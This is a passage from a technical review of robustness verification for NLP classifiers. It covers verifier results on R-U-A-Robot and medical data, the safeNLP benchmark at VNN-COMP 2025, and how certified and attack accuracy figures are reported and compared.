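Adversarial training inside the boxes raised the share that Marabou could prove from 11.69% to 45.12% on R-U-A-Robot, and from 61.57% to 82.24% on the medical data. Simply adding the rewordings to the training data did not help, and on the medical data it lowered the share to 38.22%.

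The results only partly support Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge of realistic rewordings makes this training effective. On R-U-A-Robot, training inside plain cubes with ε = 0.05 let Marabou verify 41.93% of the word-level boxes, almost as many as training inside the boxes themselves. On the medical data, Marabou verified far fewer boxes after training with cubes than after training with boxes (66.22%), but ERAN verified slightly more (59.76%, compared with 57.36%).

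The choice of verifier matters about as much as the training. On one set of boxes for a medical classifier, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting into cases, verified 88.41% of the boxes, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. CORA verified only 29.10% of the boxes, but 55.73% of the regions when it enclosed the same rewordings in zonotopes instead. Although Marabou is complete in theory, it must have left at least 6% of the boxes undecided, because α,β-CROWN verified that many more.

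A larger encoder made verification harder. With ordinary training on the medical data, Marabou verified 58.71% of the regions when a Sentence-BERT model with 22 million weights produced the vectors, and 13.44% when a GPT-based encoder with 2.7 billion weights produced them. The regions around the larger encoder's vectors had far greater volume.

### How much the proved regions contain

In a final experiment, Casadio and colleagues drew each box around typing errors, word-level changes and Vicuna's rewordings together, and counted only rewordings inside proved boxes. The best results were 70.6% for medical questions and 21.65% for R-U-A-Robot. These figures appear to measure how many new rewordings the certificates cover in practice.

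However, the test rewordings were almost certainly the same ones generated for the boxes. The test on R-U-A-Robot used 44,013 rewordings, exactly the number generated for its boxes: 14,450 with typing errors, 17,340 with word-level changes and 12,223 written by Vicuna. The medical figures also match, at 15,530.

If the two sets are the same, every test rewording lies inside a box by construction, unless a filter removed it beforehand. Generalisability then mostly reflects the share of boxes proved, and the published figures fit this pattern. Without the filter, Marabou proved 58.71% of the medical boxes for the ordinary classifier, and generalisability was 58.82%. After adversarial training, the figures were 70.61% and 70.05%.

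The earlier experiment is therefore better evidence about new sentences, despite its own overlap. A stricter test would build the boxes from one source of rewordings and take the test sentences from another, such as people who had not seen the originals.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof begins with vectors, so it does not cover the encoder that produces them. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge in *ANTONIO* that it would be ideal to verify the encoder and the classifier together. But the base version of BERT has about 110 million weights, and *NLP Verification* puts the limit of the best verifier at tens of millions. Because the encoder is not verified, the vector for a new rewording can land outside the region, like the point (−0.35, 0.15) in the example. The classifier may still label the rewording correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

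A word-level certificate, by contrast, covers exactly the listed variants, and anyone can look up the words in a given text to check whether it is covered.

A sentence-level region is only certain to contain the sentences used to draw it. There may be just seven of these, and running the classifier on each would check them without a proof, so verification only helps with unseen sentences. When one arrives, a system can compute its vector and check whether it lies in a verified region, but it could get the same answer by running the classifier. The proof is useful as a guarantee made in advance, and its value depends on how many real questions will fall inside the regions.

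### Regions that contain the wrong sentences

A region can also contain sentences that it should exclude. Casadio and colleagues define embedding error as the share of regions that contain the vector of at least one sentence from another class. Verifying such a region proves that the model misclassifies that sentence.

A proved region is in error if it contains a rewording of a sentence from the opposite class. No proved region did on the medical data. On R-U-A-Robot, the setting with the most errors had three among 3,400 regions, or 0.09%. Only about 744 of those regions had a proof, so the error rate among proved regions was about 0.4%. In one error, "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?", fell inside a region meant for questions about being a robot.

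These low rates are reassuring, but they are lower bounds, because the test could reveal an error only if one of its sentences fell inside the region. How much an error matters depends on the filter's purpose. If a filter misclassifies an insult as a question about the chatbot's identity, the user gets an odd reply. But if the regions were meant to contain only safe requests, the filter would be proven to let through any dangerous request inside one.

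Bad rewordings can cause embedding errors because they stretch the box towards other meanings. Some of Vicuna's rewordings were only odd, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!", but others changed the meaning, such as "How many years will I be contagious?" for "How long will I be contagious?". Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings for R-U-A-Robot. One judged the original label still correct for 78% of them and the other for 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones.

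A filter that removed rewordings whose vectors differed too much from the original's raised the share of proved boxes on R-U-A-Robot from 15.92% to 21.89%. The filter cannot replace human judgment, because it relies on the encoder whose errors it is supposed to catch. It kept over 99% of the word-level rewordings of questions about the chatbot's identity.

The proofs also cover only one class, the questions that the filter must catch. A classifier that assigned every sentence to that class would pass every proof. Adversarial training moved some classifiers in this direction. With the largest encoder on R-U-A-Robot, the adversarially trained classifier caught 99.8% of the questions about the chatbot's identity, but only 60.18% of the sentences it flagged were such questions. If the two classes are equally common, it flagged about two thirds of the unrelated sentences. With the small Sentence-BERT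 encoder, adversarial training lowered the share of flagged sentences that were such questions from 95.68% to 84.97%.

### The safeNLP benchmark

In 2024, Casadio and colleagues contributed safeNLP, a benchmark made with ANTONIO, to VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. It was the competition's first benchmark on language. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers of the size given above, one for R-U-A-Robot and one for the medical data. Each of the 1,080 instances pairs one classifier with one box that has 30 coordinates. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the positive class or to find a point where it doesn't. At 20 seconds each, the instances take exactly the six hours the competition allows per benchmark.

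A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets none for an undecided instance. A tool that guesses therefore gains points only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. If tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

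The 2025 results on safeNLP were as follows:

| Tool | Reported as proved | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 0 | 10,800 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 0 | 10,700 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 0 | 9,780 |
| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 0 | 9,760 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 1 | 9,670 |
| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 21 | 6,950 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 | 0 | 3,480 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance and NeuralSAT all but ten, so the benchmark no longer separates the best tools. Five tools found nearly all the counterexamples, and most of the differences between them come from the proofs.

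SobolBox's result is misleading. SobolBox samples points from the box, improves the most promising ones, and reports the box as safe if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound, so they are closer to failed attacks than to proofs. If α,β-CROWN's 647 counterexamples are valid, at most 433 boxes are safe, and at least 362 of SobolBox's 795 "proved" results are wrong. The organisers penalised only 21. If they had deducted 150 points for each of the 362, SobolBox would have scored below −47,000.

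Wooding (2026) announced similar procedures in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* for the next competition, which took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers again ran all the tools themselves on standard hardware.

### What a solved instance means

A safeNLP score measures how well the verifier performs, not how robust the classifiers are. α,β-CROWN got a perfect score even though it found counterexamples for 60% of the boxes, and the classifiers were robust on only the other 40%.

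The model assigns the positive class to every vector inside a proved box, and therefore to any sentence whose vector falls there. The proof doesn't show how many such sentences exist or whether they are all actually positive.

A counterexample is even harder to interpret. It is a list of 30 numbers that the classifier gets wrong, and the encoder may not produce those numbers for any sentence. The classifier could therefore be right on every real question in a box that fails the test. A successful word-substitution attack, by contrast, produces a text that anyone can read and submit to the classifier. An evaluator could search for such a text by encoding many more rewordings and checking whether the classifier gets any of those near the counterexample wrong.

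### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found that some counterexamples were valid on one machine but not on another. Machines can round differently, so if the wrong class leads by only 0.0000001 on one, the right class may lead slightly on another.

The organisers therefore calculated the results under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they reran it on their own machine. The tolerant rule also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by no more than 0.000001. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the choice of rule only swapped fifth and sixth place.

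The number of incorrect results changed much more. Over all regular benchmarks, SobolBox's total rose from 55 under the strict rule to 437 under the tolerant one. CORA's rose from 2 to 20, NNV's from 0 to 19, NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17 and PyRAT's from 0 to 2. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule. The tolerant rule accepts more counterexamples, so more claims of safety turn out to be contradicted. Most of SobolBox's increase probably comes from the unsound results on safeNLP.

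Neither rule is completely fair. The strict rule can reject a counterexample that fooled the network on the machine that found it, and the tolerant rule can penalise a correct proof. For example, if the right class leads everywhere in a box, but by only 0.0000005 at one point, a proof of this is valid, yet that point counts as a counterexample under the tolerant rule. Verifiers could avoid most of these disputes by proving that the right class leads by more than the tolerance, and by searching for counterexamples where a wrong class leads by more than the tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that hold on different hardware, and in the longer term they would like tools to supply proofs that others can check.

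## Reporting results so that they can be compared

The organisers of the 2025 verification competition got very different error totals for the same tools when they changed one counting rule. Papers on word substitutions involve similar choices, which researchers don't always state clearly. In a paper from June 2026, accuracy is either 90.7% or about 57%, depending on the denominator.

### What the common measures leave out

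Suppose a classifier labels ten texts. For each text it gets right, a verifier computes a certified radius, and an attack tries to change its label by replacing at most two words.

| Texts | Original answer | Certified radius | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | none | not run |
| 2 | right | 0 | succeeds |
| 1 | right | 1 | succeeds |
| 1 | right | 1 | fails |
| 3 | right | 2 | fails |
| 1 | right | 9 | fails |

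A paper could summarise these results with any of the following figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Certified accuracy, one word | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Certified accuracy, two words | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Certified accuracy, three words | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Attack accuracy | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Accuracy among texts correct before the attack | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
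| Average certified radius, all texts | 17 / 10 | 1.7 words |
| Average certified radius, correct texts | 17 / 8 | 2.1 words |

If C is clean accuracy and s is the attack success rate, attack accuracy is

A = C × (1 − s)

and 1 − s is the accuracy among texts that were correct before the attack. Neither s nor 1 − s reveals how many texts the classifier got wrong to begin with. If it had also misclassified the three breakable texts in their original form, attack accuracy would still be 50%. But the success rate would fall to zero and the accuracy among initially correct texts would rise to 100%, although the classifier had become worse.

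A paper's definition of attack success rate doesn't always make clear which texts are in the denominator. Li, Xu and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number of "all texts attempted", which could include texts the model misclassified before the attack. Their figures for BERT on AG News show that the denominator includes only correctly classified texts. Clean accuracy is 94.5%, accuracy under TextFooler is 19.1% and the success rate is 79.6%. If the success rate were a share of all texts, the last two would add up to the clean accuracy, but they add up to 98.7%. If it is a share of the correctly classified texts, accuracy under attack should be 94.5% × (1 − 0.796) = 19.3%, close to the reported 19.1%. The difference may arise because the clean accuracy comes from the full test set and the attack results from a sample.

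If misclassified texts count as zero, the average radius equals the sum of the certified accuracies at one word, two words, three words and so on. In the example, a single text with a radius of nine accounts for more than half of the total. Another classifier with a radius of two on seven texts, three on an eighth and zero on the rest would have the same average of 1.7, but its certified accuracy at two words would be 80% instead of 40%.

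A median is less sensitive to extreme values but often fails to separate methods. In the main results of Huang, Marchant and colleagues, RanMASK and CERT-ED have the same median radius on four of five datasets. The radii aren't directly comparable either, because only CERT-ED's covers insertions and deletions. The researchers therefore count the variants that each certificate covers, which they call the certified cardinality. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, a 38-word text and a radius of two substitutions, the count is about

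703 × 50,264² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹²

where 703 is the number of pairs of positions. They report the base-10 logarithm, and the 12.25 in this example matches RanMASK's median on AG News.

These counts exaggerate small differences in radius. On SatNews, CERT-ED certifies sets up to 10¹⁰ times as large as RanMASK's at the same accuracy. But in a 385-word text, raising the radius from seven substitutions to eight multiplies the number of variants by 2.4 million, so a factor of 10¹⁰ corresponds to fewer than two extra substitutions. Almost all the additional variants are nonsense, because the replacements can be any words in the vocabulary.

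### An attack result with the name of a certificate

Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers for S-GBT (Smooth Growth Bound Tensor), a training method that penalises networks whose outputs can change quickly. They say this is 23.4 percentage points higher than the result for its predecessor, the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. But the model's clean accuracy is 63.3%, so 90.7% cannot be its certified accuracy over all test questions.

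Both methods rest on a valid inequality. Let Fᵢ be one of the network's outputs, and let δⱼ be the change that a replacement makes to input coordinate j. GBM uses a number Mᵢⱼ that is at least as large as the first derivative |∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| everywhere in the input region. The output change then satisfies

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

S-GBT adds a number Tᵢⱼₖ that bounds the second derivative |∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| in the same way:

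|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

Training adds the sums of all the M and T values to the loss, so that the network learns to keep them small.

For a given network, S-GBT's bound can only be looser than GBM's, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter certified robustness. M already covers the steepest slope anywhere in the region, so GBM's inequality holds without the extra term. Take F(x) = x²/2 for x between 0 and 1, where M = 1 and T = 1. Moving from x = 0 to x = 0.4 changes the output by 0.08. GBM's bound on this change is 0.4, and S-GBT's is 0.48. A second-order bound becomes useful when it replaces M with the slope at the original text, which is zero here and gives exactly 0.08. That version requires a slope that changes smoothly, which the CNN in the S-GBT experiments doesn't have. Its max-pooling layer keeps only the strongest response in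 the text, so the slope jumps when the strongest response moves to a different position.

The penalty may still make a network more robust, but the experiments don't include any certificates. Bouri and colleagues report only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The 90.7% is the CNN's accuracy under particle swarm search, on 1,000 questions that it had classified correctly beforehand. Over all questions, the estimate is

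0.633 × 0.907 = 0.574

or about 57%. Even this isn't an upper bound on robust accuracy for the perturbation set in the paper. That set contains up to eight neighbours per word, whereas the search took its replacements from HowNet.

The GBM paper also uses the label "certified robust accuracy" for an attack result. The 84.3% it reports on IMDB is accuracy under particle swarm search. The paper reports a lead of 16.7 points over interval bound propagation (IBP) by comparing this figure with IBP's accuracy under attack, although IBP can produce real certificates.

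### Checking the baselines

S-GBT's lead of 23.4 points is the difference between its 90.7% and GBM's 67.3%. The GBM researchers attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test examples and don't mention removing those the model got wrong. Their results for IBP and three other defences are identical to those in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* by Yang, Wang and He (2022), who also attacked 1,000 random test examples. The older figures therefore appear to be shares of all examples, and the table compares them with S-GBT's on that basis. FTML, Yang, Wang and He's method, trains word vectors to lie close to those of their synonyms and far from those of other words.

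| Model | Defence | Clean accuracy | Published attack accuracy | Over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| CNN | GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| CNN | FTML | 69.4% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| CNN | IBP | 63.1% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| LSTM | S-GBT | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |
| LSTM | GBM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| LSTM | FTML | 71.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| LSTM | IBP | 54.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

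For the CNN, S-GBT goes from 23.4 points ahead of GBM to 9.9 points behind. The same conversion puts S-GBT below GBM in all 12 comparisons in the paper (two models, two datasets and three attacks). If GBM's figures also covered only questions the model initially answered correctly, its 67.3% would become 49.0%, and S-GBT would lead by 8.4 points. The wording of the GBM paper makes this less likely, but only the results for each question could rule it out.

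The attacks may also differ. Yang, Wang and He limit synonyms to eight neighbours in all their experiments, and the three attacks reduce IBP's accuracy on IMDB to almost the same level (75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9% for the CNN). In the GBM experiments, accuracy was 76.3% under the attack that used WordNet, 76.6% under the one that used counter-fitted vectors, and 84.3% under particle swarm search, which used HowNet. GBM's strong result under particle swarm search may therefore partly reflect a different word list.

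The choice of baselines also matters. FTML beats GBM in six of the 12 comparisons on the published figures. Neither the GBM paper nor the S-GBT paper includes FTML, even though their other baseline figures match those in the FTML paper.

### Turning the inequality into a certificate

Someone with the trained S-GBT or GBM model could compute real certificates in four steps:

1. Bound the whole network, from the word vectors to the class scores. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues compute the bounds only for the last step in each reading direction. A replacement earlier in the text reaches that step through the network's internal state, so the verifier has to bound the change in this state at every step. For the CNN, the bounds stop at the pooling layer and must be extended through the final layer.
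2. For each position in a text, find the largest change that any permitted replacement makes to each coordinate of the word vector. These are the values of |δⱼ|.
3. Insert them into the inequality to obtain a maximum change B for each class score. The verifier can certify the text if the correct class y leads every other class k by enough:

   F_y(x) − F_k(x) > B_y + B_k

4. Report the certified texts as a share of all test texts.

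Without these steps, we can't infer much about certified accuracy from smaller derivative bounds. GBM training reduced the sum of the bounds for an LSTM's last step from 96.50 to 45.33. But if the correct class leads by 2 and B_y + B_k falls from 10 to 5, the verifier still can't certify the text. For long reviews, the sum over all coordinates of all replaceable words may well be too large for certification, which might leave certified accuracy close to zero.

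### Three methods on IMDB

Certificates can also be hard to compare even when they are computed correctly. The table shows the certified accuracy that two groups of researchers measured on IMDB for IBP, SAFER and CISS, and the conditions they used.

| | Ye and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | 79.74% | 68.60% |
| SAFER with a CNN | 81.16% | not tested |
| SAFER with BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% |
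| CISS with BERT | not tested | 76.45% |
| Synonyms | cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | table of Jia and colleagues |
| Allowed error rate per text | 1% | 0.1% |
| Copies per text | 5,000 | 30,000 for CISS |

When Zhao and colleagues tested IBP and CISS under the same conditions, CISS led by almost eight points. A reader who instead compared Ye and colleagues' result for IBP with Zhao and colleagues' result for CISS would conclude that IBP is better by 3.3 points. SAFER was likewise seven points worse than CISS in the direct comparison, although its reported 87.35% is about 11 points above CISS's result.

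The larger synonym table that Zhao and colleagues used is probably the main reason. Even papers that use the same table may allow different substitutions. Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% certified accuracy with IBP after a language model had filtered out unsuitable replacements, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported 68.60% without a filter. Removing the filter allows more substitutions, which makes certification harder, although differences in training may also have contributed to the gap.

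Confidence levels and sample counts affect voting certificates. With n copies, an allowed error rate δ and K classes, SAFER's verifier requires the correct class's measured lead to exceed the theoretical minimum by

2 × √((ln(1/δ) + ln K) / (2n))

For two classes, this is 4.6 percentage points with Ye and colleagues' settings. It would be 15.7 points with only 300 copies and an error rate of 5%.

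For CISS, certified accuracy on IMDB fell only from 76.45% to 75.25% when Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of copies from 30,000 to 300 and raised the allowed error rate from 0.1% to 5%. Using fewer copies saves considerable computing time, since the larger sample took about 12 hours on one V100 GPU for 25,000 reviews, but the higher error rate makes the certificates less reliable. If 5,000 of the reviews were not robust, the verifier could wrongly certify up to 250 of them on average at the 5% level, compared with five at the 0.1% level. Those 250 reviews would account for one percentage point of certified accuracy, almost as much as the measured difference.

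Comparing results also requires knowing which examples were tested. Ye and colleagues say they used 1,250 IMDB reviews, which would make SAFER's lead of 1.42 points over IBP with a CNN about 18 reviews. But each review would then count for 0.08 points, and no whole number of reviews out of 1,250 gives SAFER's 81.16% or IBP's 79.74%. The figures could be averages over several runs, or come from a different subset. Publishing counts as well as percentages would make clear how many reviews were used.

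### A reporting template

The most useful addition to any paper would be a file with one line per test example, giving the original answer, the verifier's result, the attack's result and the fewest word changes that caused an error. Readers could then calculate every measure in this section and compare two methods on the same texts.

Voting classifiers such as CISS need an extra entry because they can abstain when the vote is close. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 texts right, gets 100 wrong and abstains on 100, counting abstentions as errors gives a clean accuracy of 80%, and leaving them out gives 88.9%. Either convention can work if the paper states it and uses the same denominator throughout. In a related case, where the prediction and the certificate disagree, Huang, Marchant and colleagues keep the prediction and record a radius of zero.

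The template below uses the IMDB result of Jia and colleagues for a CNN with certified training as an example.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Exact rule, word lists, filters, limit on changed words, and code that generates the set | Up to eight neighbours within 0.5, language-model filter with a limit of 5, no limit on changed words |
| Test examples | Number, method of selection and identifiers | 1,000 random test reviews |
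| Clean accuracy | Correct original answers, as a share of all the examples | About 81% |
| Certified accuracy | Proved examples, as a share of the same total | 742 of 1,000 (74.2%) |
| Attack accuracy | Examples still correct after the attack, as a share of the same total, with the search method and budget | 750 of 1,000 (75.0%), genetic search with 60 variants and 40 rounds |
| Undecided share | Examples neither proved nor broken, with timeouts listed separately | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
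| Confidence level | Allowed error rate per text and for the whole test set, and number of copies | Not applicable, because the certificates are deterministic |
| Abstentions | Number, and how they count towards each accuracy | None |
| Compute | Hardware and time for training, certification and attack | Five seconds to certify, more than three hours to attack |
| Invalid replacements | Audited share of replacements that change the meaning, and share of examples with a label-changing variant, with sample sizes | No audit of the certified set |
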